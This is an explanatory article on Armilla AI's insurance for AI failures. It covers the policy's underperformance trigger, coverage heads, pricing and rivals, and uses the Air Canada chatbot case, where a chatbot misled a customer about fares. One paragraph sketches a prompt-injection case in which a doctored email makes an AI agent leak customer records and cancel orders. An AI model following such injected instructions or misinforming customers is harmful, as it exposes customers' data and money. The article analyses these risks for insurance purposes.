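# Armilla AI's Lloyd's-backed insurance for AI failures

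## What was launched in April 2025, and why there was a market for it

Armilla AI is a Toronto start-up that designs and sells insurance for companies that build or use artificial intelligence. In April 2025 it launched a liability policy with underwriters from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, led by the specialty insurer Chaucer. Armilla and Chaucer designed the policy to pay legal costs and damages when a customer or another outsider sues a business over harm done by an AI system that performed worse than expected.

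Insurers call this third-party liability cover. It pays when someone else claims against the policyholder, but does not cover the policyholder's own losses, such as sales lost while a faulty system is offline. Chaucer (2025) listed the failures it had in mind: hallucinations (false or misleading AI outputs), model drift (a decline in performance over time) and other "mechanical" departures from the system's expected behaviour. Companies buy the product as a stand-alone policy, not as an extra clause in one they already hold.

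### Who sells the policy and who carries the loss

Lloyd's is a marketplace of separate underwriters, not an insurance company. As Lloyd's explains in *How the market works*, investors called members supply the capital and form syndicates, which accept the risks. A managing agent runs each syndicate and employs its underwriters, who decide which risks to take and at what price. At the end of 2022 the market had 77 syndicates and 52 managing agents. The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees them and provides the infrastructure, but the members underwrite the policies, according to *Understanding our marketplace*. "Lloyd's-backed" therefore means that particular syndicates have taken on the risk. Armilla (2025) described them in its launch release as "certain underwriters at Lloyd's, including Chaucer".

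Armilla is a coverholder, which Lloyd's, in *Coverholders*, defines as a company that a managing agent has authorised to enter into insurance contracts on a syndicate's behalf. The wider industry term is managing general agent. The contract that grants this authority is called a binding authority, or binder. According to *Coverholders and Risk Takers*, in the trade magazine Rough Notes, the binder sets the limits of the coverholder's authority, the policy wordings it must use and the commission it earns, and often lists several syndicates to spread the risk. *Introduction to Lloyd's*, from the British tax authority HMRC, states that a coverholder acts as agent of the managing agent, not of the policyholder. A company that lets Armilla inspect its AI system is therefore dealing with the insurers' representative.

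Armilla assesses applicants, issues the policies and takes a cut of the premiums, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom*, while Chaucer and the other insurers cover the claims. Armilla could hardly have covered them itself, because a single claim at the policy's launch limit of US$15 million would have exceeded everything investors had put into the firm. Hemmadi cited PitchBook data showing that the 12-person company had raised US$5.48 million in total. BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* had earlier reported a total of US$7 million.

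Chaucer leads the binder, which at Lloyd's means it negotiates the terms on which other underwriters join. In May 2025, Hemmadi named Axis Capital, an insurer headquartered in Bermuda, as a second backer, and by November 2026 Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* listed a third, Convex. Neither launch release gave the share of losses each insurer bears.

### From the Lloyd's Lab to the launch

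Armilla started in 2020 and entered insurance through the Lloyd's Lab, an accelerator where start-ups develop products with people from the market. The Lab chose 13 teams from more than 200 applicants for its tenth cohort, which began work on 24 April 2023, according to Lloyd's announcement *Lloyd's Lab announces 13 InsurTechs joining first ever European-focused cohort* (2023). In the Lab, Armilla designed the liability insurance and a warranty that compensates buyers if an AI model misses its promised metrics. Lloyd's names both products in its profile *Armilla AI*. While there, Armilla also secured more underwriting capacity from Lloyd's syndicates. The warranty reached the market first, with Chaucer among its backers.

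Chaucer then became a part-owner of Armilla by joining its seed round, which closed in December 2023. Armilla (2024) announced the round on 15 February 2024. Mistral Venture Partners led it, and another insurance provider, Greenlight Re, also took part. Armilla gave the amount as $4.5 million, and BetaKit specified US$4.5 million (C$6 million). The law firm Torys, in *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, mistakenly gave the US figure in Canadian dollars.

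Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder later in 2024. Applications for that status need a sponsoring managing agent, in this case Chaucer, which starts the process and guides the applicant through it. Because Chaucer is also an investor in Armilla and the lead underwriter of its policies, its executives' praise for Armilla's technical skill isn't independent. But Chaucer also has a reason to want Armilla to be selective about whom it insures. Chaucer pays when Armilla chooses badly, and claims on a few large policies could cost it far more than a stake from a US$4.5 million funding round is worth.

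Chaucer announced the product on 22 April 2025, almost exactly two years after the Lab cohort began. Armilla followed on 30 April with a release that focused on the weaknesses of existing policies. On 11 May the Financial Times introduced the product to general readers in a report that Armilla republished as *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). The report also clarified a condition that the two releases had left vague. The insurer would pay for an AI mistake only if it judged that the system had fallen below initial expectations.

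Chaucer first offered the policy to "US insureds with global territorial limits", so an American company could be covered for a claim brought in Germany, but a German company could not buy the policy. An Armilla representative told Insurance Journal that the firm was starting in North America and planned to launch in the United Kingdom and the European Union. Eighteen months later, Armilla's website still listed distribution only through licensed brokers in the United States and Canada. According to the site's disclaimer, the US brokers must be surplus lines brokers. Surplus lines are the part of the American market where insurers without a licence in a given state may cover risks that licensed, or "admitted", insurers tend to decline.

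In January 2026 Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organisation and widened the list of failures covered (Armilla, 2026). In February it joined with Chaucer to launch Vanguard AI, which combines Armilla's policy with Chaucer's own cyber and technology insurance and sets out in advance how to divide a claim that involves both. Chaucer presented this as a way to avoid disputes. Its head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, also said that AI losses should not distort lines of insurance that were not designed or priced to absorb them, a reason closer to the insurer's own interest.

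### The gap in older policies

Tuggey's worry is the insurer's side of a problem that Armilla had raised with buyers at launch. Most companies held liability policies whose drafters had not considered generative AI (which produces text, images or code). Those policies neither included nor excluded AI losses. The industry calls this uncertain protection "silent AI cover", and policyholders find out whether they have it when a claim arises. Affirmative cover removes that doubt by naming AI failures in the policy as something the insurer pays for. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, compared the situation to the early years of cyber risk, when insurers discovered that old policies might require them to pay for hacking losses. They responded first with exclusions and later with dedicated cyber policies.

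*The End of 'Silent AI'*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains why insurance policies' silence about AI can hurt even a well-insured policyholder. The legal nature of a claim usually determines which policy responds, whatever technology was involved. A defect in a software product may fall under a technology policy. Bias in an AI hiring tool looks like an employment claim, and an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot may trigger a cyber or privacy claim. Each policy has its own exclusions, so the way a plaintiff's lawyer frames the complaint can determine whether any insurer pays.

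The nearest existing product was technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), the usual liability policy for firms that supply technology products or services. Armilla argued that these policies often have limits that are too low and do not extend to customised models, and that many large companies outside the technology industry have no blanket policy of this kind for the AI they build in-house. Preet Gill of Lockton, a broker that offers Armilla's product to its clients, told the Financial Times that a general policy covering up to $5 million of losses might have a $25,000 sublimit, or cap within that total, for AI-related liabilities. Under such a policy, a company that lost a $1 million judgment over its chatbot would recover $25,000 and have to pay the other $975,000 itself. Gill was describing what a policy might contain, not a market average, and Lockton has an interest in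 selling Armilla's product. Still, the example shows that a policy can mention AI explicitly and pay very little for AI-related losses.

The size of the coverage gap in 2025 is debatable. Ramakrishnan acknowledged to Hemmadi that many businesses already had partial protection under their cyber, errors or employment policies. The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) go further in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that several existing forms of silent liability insurance already cover AI liability and that fears about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They also expect affirmative AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which began small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their position is compatible with a modest version of Armilla's pitch, in which buyers already had some cover but could not be sure of its terms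 or amount, but it is harder to reconcile with the suggestion that buyers had no cover.

Evidence of demand at launch was similarly mixed. Armilla pointed to more than 150 American lawsuits over AI incidents in five years, a count by researchers at George Washington University. The count is weak evidence of claims of the kind this policy addresses. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined a database of AI litigation in 2026 and found that 150 of 249 generative AI suits, or 60 percent, concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Hinton (2026) wrote in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that the insurance debate assumes an AI output harmed someone, whereas most of the litigation is about how companies built the models.

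Some of the demand may come from contracts rather than court cases. Armilla reports in *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, a sales page for AI vendors, that large corporate buyers now include AI insurance in their purchasing conditions. It also cites an October 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which 90 percent of 600 corporate insurance buyers signalled a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Their answers did not commit them to buying any, and actual spending was small. Hemmadi cited a Deloitte estimate of US$80 million in AI insurance premiums for 2025, rising to US$4.77 billion by 2032.

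### How insurers have moved since

The case for a separate policy grew stronger in 2026, as insurers began to exclude AI from their standard products. In January the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms, introduced exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability insurance. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. ISO's forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but these exclusions are optional, and RAND's researchers had no data on how many insurers had adopted them. The exclusions also do not affect every AI claim. If a customer loses money because a chatbot misquoted a price, the loss is none of these three harms, and the claim would be made under an errors and omissions policy with or without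 the exclusions.

The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for its specialty lines. It applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, the content AI generates, relations with AI vendors, staff training and a company's public statements about AI. Hinton notes that an executive who overstates the firm's AI capabilities or discloses too little, and then faces a shareholder suit, would have no cover. Fenwick describes similar "absolute" exclusions in several insurers' policies for directors' liability and employment claims.

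State commissioners approved more than 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses from their corporate policies, The Information reported on 23 April 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites that figure and adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year.

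These figures count exclusions that insurers have permission to use. After an insurer files an exclusion and a regulator approves it, the insurer can choose whether to add it to a policy at renewal, and the policyholder loses cover only if it does. CSIS interprets the filings as insurers securing the option to exclude AI, and says most current business liability policies are still generally understood to cover it. CSIS expects that to change, possibly at the next round of renewals.

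RAND's Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson have mapped the market in most detail. For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026, they read the filings that insurers had made with state regulators. As Hinton relates, they sorted insurers, or "carriers", into three groups, though one company can belong to different groups for different types of insurance:

- Carriers that exclude AI losses, such as Berkley. RAND identified these directly from the filings.
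- Carriers that cover them expressly. Munich Re insures both developers and users of AI against underperformance, hallucination and bias, among other failures. AXA XL and Coalition have added narrower clauses to existing policies, and a few specialists, including Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sell stand-alone policies.
- Carriers that have taken no position. This is the largest group, and RAND inferred its membership by elimination.

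Customers of carriers that are silent on AI may still be covered, but a dispute becomes more likely. RAND's review of admitted-market filings would miss Armilla's policies because Armilla sells through surplus lines. The review found no stand-alone AI policy, as one would expect if the other specialists also sell that way.

Armilla is one of a growing number of companies that offer insurance for AI risks. Munich Re has sold it since 2018. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and in November Cowbell launched a stand-alone policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.

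## What the policy covers and what makes it pay

The AI insurance policies now on the market differ most in their triggers, the conditions that must be met before they pay. Armilla's 2025 policy was designed to cover a third party's claim only if the AI system had underperformed, so its value depends heavily on what "underperformed" means.

The sellers described the condition for a payout in three ways. Chaucer referred to deviations from expected behaviour. Armilla's launch release used an AI system's failure to perform as intended, and the Financial Times report that Armilla republished used performance below "initial expectations". These standards differ, because a developer might intend a chatbot to answer every question correctly but expect, after testing, that some answers will be wrong. One wrong answer would then be a failure to perform as intended but consistent with the expected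 behaviour.

According to the Financial Times, which gives the most exact account, the policy pays only if a third party claims for harm done by the system and the system's performance has fallen below a baseline measured or agreed at the start, so a single mistake is not enough. Ramakrishnan explained that Armilla assesses a model, decides whether it can accept the risk that the model will degrade, and pays compensation if it does.

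Armilla also promised protection "regardless of fault" in its release, which suggests that the policy can pay even if the policyholder was not careless. The person suing may still have to prove carelessness, since a company owes damages only where the law makes it liable.

### From 95 percent to 85 percent

In an example Armilla gave the newspaper, the insurance could pay if a chatbot that initially gave correct information in 95 percent of cases fell to 85 percent. If the chatbot gave 10,000 answers a month, that decline would raise the number of wrong answers from 500 to 1,500. But a customer who sues is complaining about one wrong answer, which the chatbot might also have given before the decline.

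The policy could handle this in at least two ways. It could cover every claim that arises while the system is below its baseline, in which case all 1,500 errors would qualify. Or it could cover only errors caused by the decline. A policyholder could rarely prove that the decline caused a particular error, but it could argue from the error rates. If the decline added 1,000 errors to the original 500, the chance that any given error is one of the added ones is 1,000 in 1,500, or about 67 percent. That would meet the usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". If accuracy had fallen only to 91 percent, the chatbot would have made 900 errors, 400 of them added, and the chance would be 44 percent. On this reasoning, the policy would pay nothing until the error rate had more than doubled.

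The measurement period also matters. If a chatbot's accuracy is 95 percent for eleven months and 85 percent in the twelfth, its monthly accuracy has dropped ten points, but its average for the year, with equal traffic each month, is just above 94 percent. Sample size matters too, because a chatbot that is still 95 percent accurate could easily score anywhere from 91 to 99 percent on a sample of 100 answers.

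The insurers, for whom Armilla acts, judge whether the chatbot's performance has fallen, while the policyholder has the chatbot's records and wants the claim paid. On its sales page for AI vendors, Armilla tells them to ask whether their existing policies define "caused by AI" or let the insurer decide at claim time. Buyers have the same reason to ask how Armilla's own policy defines underperformance.

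### The Air Canada case and two harder ones

The best-known chatbot claim shows how much an insurance payout can depend on the policy's trigger. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided it as a small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused him a partial refund. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

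Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The tribunal instead asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and one misleading answer was enough to show that it had not. The airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, including its error rate. If the chatbot had given the same answer about bereavement fares since its launch, its performance had not declined. To collect on the policy, Air Canada would therefore have needed to prove that its chatbot had performed worse than expected, which Moffatt did not have to prove to win.

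An overall accuracy score might not have helped the airline either. If one question in a thousand concerned bereavement fares, the chatbot could have answered every one of those questions wrongly and still scored 95 percent. The C$812 loss would probably also have fallen within the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. A claim worth making would more likely arise if the chatbot had misled many customers in the same way.

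A chatbot that is 85 percent correct when the cover begins, and stays there, makes 1,500 errors in 10,000 answers. It makes as many errors as the chatbot that fell from 95 percent, but it has not declined. If the baseline is the measured level, the policy would not pay. If the baseline is a level the company had promised or forecast, the chatbot may have been underperforming since its first day. Chaucer's Tom Graham told the Financial Times that his group would not insure systems it judged excessively prone to breakdown, so many such systems would never get cover.

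The trigger looks least generous when a good system makes a rare and expensive mistake. Suppose an assistant is correct 99.9 percent of the time, stays at that level, and one day falsely tells a client's bank that the client is committing fraud. The damages could run to millions of dollars, but on the Financial Times account, the policy would not pay, because the insurer expected one error in every 1,000 answers. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its AI insurance notes that even a model built to the highest standards will sometimes be wrong.

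### The "all risks" form of 2026

Armilla has since described its cover more broadly, announcing a revised "all risks" policy on 21 January 2026 (Armilla, 2026). In insurance, the phrase usually means that a policy covers every cause of loss it does not exclude, rather than only the causes it lists. Armilla named six kinds of liability that the policy addresses. Its undated brief for buyers, *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*, lists the same six but ties five of them to underperformance.

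| Head of cover | January 2026 announcement | Brief for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Others' financial loss from hallucination, inaccuracies, drift or measurable underperformance | Others' financial loss from underperformance, with hallucinations as an example |
| Model output | Claims over harmful or misleading outputs, such as defamation or exposed trade secrets | Similar claims, where the system is underperforming |
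| AI agents | Incorrect decisions, improper use of tools, failures to escalate | Claims over underperforming agents |
| Privacy and data leakage without a security breach | Claims and regulatory investigations over unintended disclosures | Much the same, with no mention of underperformance |
| Property damage | Damage to others' property by AI | Damage that a system's underperformance causes |
| Regulatory violations | Defence costs and insurable fines under AI laws | Defence costs and fines in investigations of underperformance |

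The differences could decide whether a claim is paid. In the January list, hallucination and underperformance are alternatives, so a single hallucination that cost a customer money might be enough. In the brief, hallucination is a form of underperformance, so it is unclear whether one hallucination counts or whether the system must have begun to hallucinate more often. If the stricter reading is right, the name "all risks" overstates the coverage, because the policy would cover many kinds of harm, but mostly only when they were caused by a system doing worse than expected.

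The scenarios on Armilla's website in November 2026 don't make clear whether the policy pays only when an AI performs worse than expected. In one, a procurement firm's policy lists an order-accuracy "Model Metric" for its AI agent. The agent falls below the metric and orders from the wrong suppliers, clients claim their extra costs, and the policy pays. In another, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not offer. Customers bring a class action, and the policy pays the settlement and agreed defence costs. This scenario doesn't mention a metric or a decline in performance. It resembles the Air Canada case, for which Armilla said in 2025 that cover would depend on worse-than-expected performance.

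Armilla may now attach a metric only to systems whose errors, such as misplaced orders, are easy to count, and use looser wording for the rest. Or the refund example may leave out the condition. Armilla warns that the scenarios are illustrative and that cover depends on the wording of the policy it issues.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and counted Armilla's liability policy as expressly covering 30 of the threats. They counted a threat as covered if a seller's public materials named it or used a description broad enough to include it, and they caution that a count based on actual contracts would be substantially lower.

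Even on a generous reading, the policy's six categories of cover have gaps, since none mentions bodily injury or copyright infringement. The copyright gap matters because many of the generative AI suits in RAND's review concerned intellectual property or model training. The regulatory category extends the policy beyond lawsuits by injured outsiders, and Armilla cites the European Union's AI Act as an example. But CSIS reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, so for now there is less for this category to pay.

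The policy has a headline limit of $25 million but covers no more than $5 million per model. A company that settled a class action over one chatbot for $8 million would recover at most $5 million. It would need large losses from at least five models to use the full $25 million. Armilla has not said publicly how it counts models. Five assistants built on one vendor's model might count as five insured models or one, and a fault in the shared model could affect them all.

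Armilla has not published the liability policy's exclusions, deductible or method of measuring performance. The exclusions matter most because they determine how much an all-risks policy covers. Armilla's earlier performance warranty, summarised in One80's *AI Warranty Term Sheet v3* (2024), excluded use of a model with data that was incomplete or misleading relative to the data Armilla had evaluated. A similar exclusion in the liability policy could rule out some claims for model drift, which often begins with a change in the data.

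### Vanguard AI and the division of a loss

Vanguard AI, Armilla's February 2026 package with Chaucer, also deals with uncertainty over which of a company's policies should pay. Chaucer's policy pays for ransomware, data breaches, system outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy pays for erroneous outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents, provided that "no cyber event has occurred". The cyber policy has its own limit of $10 million, so AI claims do not use up the cyber cover. If an incident involves both cyber and AI failures, the rules divide the claim "by harm".

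Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, would test those rules. Suppose a doctored email causes a company's AI agent to send customer records to the attacker and cancel several clients' orders. If losses are divided by type of harm, the cyber policy might cover the privacy claims and the AI policy the clients' losses. But if the email counts as a cyber event, the AI policy's condition is not met, and the whole loss might fall under the cyber policy, which has a lower limit. Leung and colleagues treat it as an open question whether prompt injection is "unauthorized access" under a cyber policy.

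Companies that sell AI face a similar problem even without an attacker. When their product gives a wrong answer, the error is both AI behaviour and a failure of their technology service, which tech E&O insurance is meant to cover. Armilla (2026) promises that Vanguard AI will spare policyholders such disputes. Whether it does depends on how the rules separate these categories, and the two companies have not published the rules.

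Vanguard AI still commits its sellers to more than some larger insurers have been willing to state. In September 2026, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but did not say which, as Hinton (2026) observed in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

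### How aiSure and Testudo decide when to pay

Munich Re's aiSure avoids much of this vagueness by stating a numerical performance threshold in the policy, which the parties check against real outcomes. In the version for AI vendors, the vendor guarantees a level of performance to a customer, and Munich Re covers the compensation the vendor owes if the system falls short. The customer does not have to sue. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that offers this cover with Munich Re, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property valuation model might have to come within 10 percent of the final sale price, or a fraud detector might have to catch at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions.

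A fixed metric can cover even rare errors. In Munich Re's example, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch every fraud, so one missed case triggers a payout. But the insurer needs past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened. That is harder to get for chatbots, because many conversations never yield a right answer to check against, as house sales and fraud investigations eventually do. Armilla's less precise trigger can extend to defamation or an invented refund policy, but it leaves more room for argument afterwards. The two insurers' cover overlaps somewhat, since Munich Re also sells aiSure cover for a company's own losses and for lawsuits, including those alleging discrimination by AI.

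Testudo, a Lloyd's coverholder that began underwriting in January 2026, does not use a performance test. CSIS describes Testudo's trigger as litigation on a "claims-made" basis, meaning the policy covers claims made during the policy period. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the American insurance agents' association Big I, set out planned cover that includes financial loss from negligent errors or misrepresentations in AI outputs, as well as copyright infringement and bodily injury, the two harms missing from Armilla's list.

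Moffatt's claim would fit that description closely, because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and nobody would need to know the chatbot's error rate. A rare error by a good system could also qualify, as could an error by a system that had always been poor. But where the loss is purely financial, Testudo's policy requires negligence, while Armilla advertises protection regardless of fault. Testudo also planned to insure only companies that use other firms' generative AI, not those that develop or customise it. Its limit is lower than Armilla's, at $9.25 million per policyholder after Atrium and QBE joined its insurers in 2026. A policy without a baseline doesn't need a technical test of the system. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that the firm could quote a price within an hour.

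These rivals also bear on Armilla's claim to have launched the first affirmative AI liability policy. Munich Re started in 2018, but its early cover does not refute the claim because it backed performance guarantees and, according to Bertram, was not labelled as AI cover at the time. Vouch, an American insurance company for start-ups, is a stronger counterexample. *The Evolving Landscape of AI Insurance* (2025), published in the American legal journal *The Brief*, dates Vouch's AI insurance programme to February 2024, and Leung and colleagues classify it as affirmative cover. The National Law Review's *Affirmative Artificial Intelligence Insurance Coverages Emerge* called Armilla's policy only "among the first". Lloyd's makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that Armilla was the first coverholder to deal solely in AI liability insurance.

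## How the underwriters assess and price an AI system

Insurers usually set prices using years of claims data. A motor insurer knows how often drivers of a given age crash and what the crashes cost. AI liability has no comparable history, and the economics website Econofact lists the lack of reliable incident data among the reasons insurers doubt they can cover large AI losses.

Armilla examines the model itself. Ramakrishnan told a trade interviewer that the firm can look at "the source of that risk" and project the probability that a model will fail (Thaler, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). He said Armilla had tested many systems, and that the results indicate how likely failure is in different uses and what losses might follow.

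Armilla reports more than 500 evaluations. An evaluation records how a system performed in a test, but not whether anyone later sued over the system. Even with records of lawsuits, 500 would be a small sample. If Armilla had followed 500 systems for a year and seen five claims, its best estimate of the claim rate would be 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 percent. The right price could then be a third of Armilla's estimate or more than double it.

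### What Armilla examines

Armilla's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales*, a page for vendors seeking the performance warranty, describes the process most fully. Armilla first asks the vendor technical questions about its data, model, intended use, development practices and past testing. It then designs and runs tests for that use. The assessment covers more than 100 risk factors, including accuracy, bias, security, explainability and human oversight, and can take as little as a week.

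The assessment plan depends on what the system is for, because a metric that suits one use may be meaningless in another. BUDDI AI, an early warranty customer that automates medical coding, promised hospitals that it would code more than 70 percent of patient charts automatically, at 95 percent accuracy (Armilla, 2023). Both numbers matter, since a system could reach 95 percent accuracy by attempting only the easy charts.

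Performance tests measure results of this kind. Robustness tests check whether those results hold when inputs are unusual or hostile, and bias tests compare results across demographic groups. Armilla also offers red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. According to Armilla's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts*, the findings feed into both the warranty and the liability insurance.

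For the liability policy, the underwriters also use governance documents, which show how a company supervises its AI, and data on lawsuits, incidents and regulation. Armilla's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* also lists audits, evaluations and monitoring records that the customer provides. Some of the evidence therefore comes from the applicant or firms it has hired, and Armilla has not said how much testing it does itself before issuing a liability policy.

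The underwriters can also refuse systems they judge too likely to break down. "We will be selective, like any other insurance company," Chaucer's Tom Graham said in the interview that Armilla republished. Neither company has published a pass mark or shown that systems with better scores produce fewer claims. When Armilla joined Appia, a consortium writing certification standards for AI, it argued that evidence is more credible when it is based on neutral, openly governed specifications, and that proprietary frameworks are less likely to give the market a common foundation.

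In November 2025, Armilla announced a warranty for MKIII, a lending platform for credit unions that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default (Armilla, 2025). Armilla tested the model's performance, fairness and robustness across different kinds of borrower. If accuracy falls below the thresholds Armilla verified, the warranty is designed to compensate for verified losses. Armilla did not publish the thresholds or the price.

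MKIII had more than five million past loan records to draw on, the kind of checkable evidence that chatbots rarely provide. Munich Re also insures the model through aiSure, but that policy covers losses that MKIII itself incurs from inaccurate predictions, according to Munich Re's *Case Study*.

### From a failure rate to a premium

The basic calculation multiplies two estimates:

Expected loss = probability of a covered failure × cost of the resulting claim

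If a system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a covered claim, and the claim would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer must charge more than that to cover the broker's and coverholder's commissions, the assessment, claims handling, a return to its investors and a margin in case the estimates are wrong.

Suppose these extras take 40 cents of every premium dollar. Expected claims of $10,000 then require a premium of $10,000 divided by 0.6, or about $16,700. If the true probability turns out to be 4 percent, expected claims rise to $20,000, more than the whole premium. A margin large enough to absorb that error would make the policy much more expensive, so uncertainty alone can make coverage unaffordable for smaller companies.

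### What the performance warranty cost

Armilla has not published prices for its liability policy, but One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (17 June 2024) gives prices for the earlier warranty. Armilla's assessment sets the performance and fairness metrics. If a model misses them, the buyer must notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem before claiming.

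The premium was 3 to 5 percent of the model's subscription price, and the warranty would pay at most the model's annual cost. For a $200,000 annual subscription, the premium would be $6,000 to $10,000 and the maximum payout $200,000. Before expenses, the insurers would therefore lose money if more than 3 to 5 percent of contracts led to full payouts each year, depending on the premium rate. They could cover partial payouts more often.

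The assessment cost another $10,000 to $20,000, more than the premium in this example. With a single customer, the warranty would cost $16,000 to $30,000 in its first year, or 8 to 15 percent of the subscription. But one assessment could serve every customer who bought the same model, so with ten customers the fee would fall to $1,000 to $2,000 each.

The exclusions help explain the low premium. Besides data unlike what Armilla had evaluated, the warranty excluded failures caused by adversarial attacks or by vendor changes that altered the model's performance. Another clause stated that Armilla was "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy" of its verification services. On a strict reading, Armilla was vouching for its own test report and not for the model's future performance, although the main coverage clause promised that the vendor's services would meet the metrics. A premium of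 3 to 5 percent is not evidence that AI models rarely disappoint their buyers, because the warranty excluded several common causes of disappointment.

These warranty prices would be a poor guide to the price of the 2025 liability policy. The subscription price fixes the warranty's maximum payout in advance, so the main unknown is how often a model will miss its metrics, which testing can help estimate. A liability claim over the same $200,000 model could cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to the policy's limit of $5 million per model.

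### Is generative AI insurable?

Insurance researchers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Berliner set out in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur at random, how large the worst loss could be, how large the average loss is, how often losses occur, and how much less the insurer knows than the customer. Two concern the market: whether premiums are adequate and affordable, and whether coverage limits are acceptable. The last two concern public policy and the law.

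In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria for the Geneva Association and found that three problems stood out: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap. CSIS cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The difference matters for a firm in Armilla's position because a policy limit can cap the size of a loss but can't make up for missing claims data. According to the full Geneva Association report (2025), data are scarce now, but losses should become frequent enough to assess in the medium term. The report also describes its ratings as "inherently subjective".

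Armilla tests AI systems mainly to learn some of what applicants already know about their reliability. A company that knows its chatbot is unreliable has more reason to buy insurance than one with a good chatbot, a problem called adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's survey, companies that had experienced serious AI failures were more interested in cover. If Armilla priced every applicant at the average failure rate, it would attract too many companies with unreliable systems and charge them too little.

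The association considers traditional AI, which makes predictions or classifications within a narrow task, relatively insurable. MKIII's loan model is one example. Generative AI scores worse because its outputs are open-ended and harder to predict, yet Armilla advertises its liability cover most prominently for chatbots and agents.

### What a test can miss

A test predicts performance only if it resembles real use, and users can ask a chatbot almost anything. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association's report that this makes it extremely difficult to anticipate every incident, even when a company uses a general-purpose language model for a specialised task.

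The rarer a failure is, the more testing it takes to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a serious error occurs less than once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers without one. For an error rate below one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 and has to check them all. Both figures assume that the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask, which is hard to arrange for a product that has not yet launched.

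Red-teaming is a partial solution, because testers look for rare failures directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. But a tester who finds a way to make a chatbot defame someone still doesn't know how often customers will do so by accident, and the premium depends on that frequency.

A week-long assessment also measures performance on a particular date, while Ramakrishnan's "probability of degradation" concerns the months that follow. In that time, the vendor may retrain the model or change its instructions. If a company's chatbot runs on another firm's model, that supplier may update it without the company noticing. The warranty excluded changes by the vendor. This protected the insurers but left the buyer with any resulting loss.

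Armilla's liability cover requires ongoing assessments of model quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Armilla has also started to take data from companies that help businesses govern and monitor their AI. The first was Trustible. According to Armilla's *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* (2025), Trustible's customers can use their governance records to apply for cover more quickly.

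Armilla has not said what happens when a later assessment goes badly. It could ask for repairs, raise the price at renewal or withdraw cover. If it could withdraw cover at once, the policyholder might lose protection just when a fall in performance had made claims more likely.

### Why a test score doesn't predict the cost of a lawsuit

Even a perfect measurement of a chatbot's error rate provides only a small part of the liability calculation, which also depends on how often errors lead to claims and how much each claim costs. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a month and is 95 percent accurate makes 6,000 errors a year. If one error in 100,000 leads to a claim, the company should expect 0.06 claims a year, or about one every 17 years. If one in 10,000 does, it should expect 0.6 claims a year. At $100,000 a claim, the expected annual loss for the same accuracy is $6,000 in the first case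 and $60,000 in the second.

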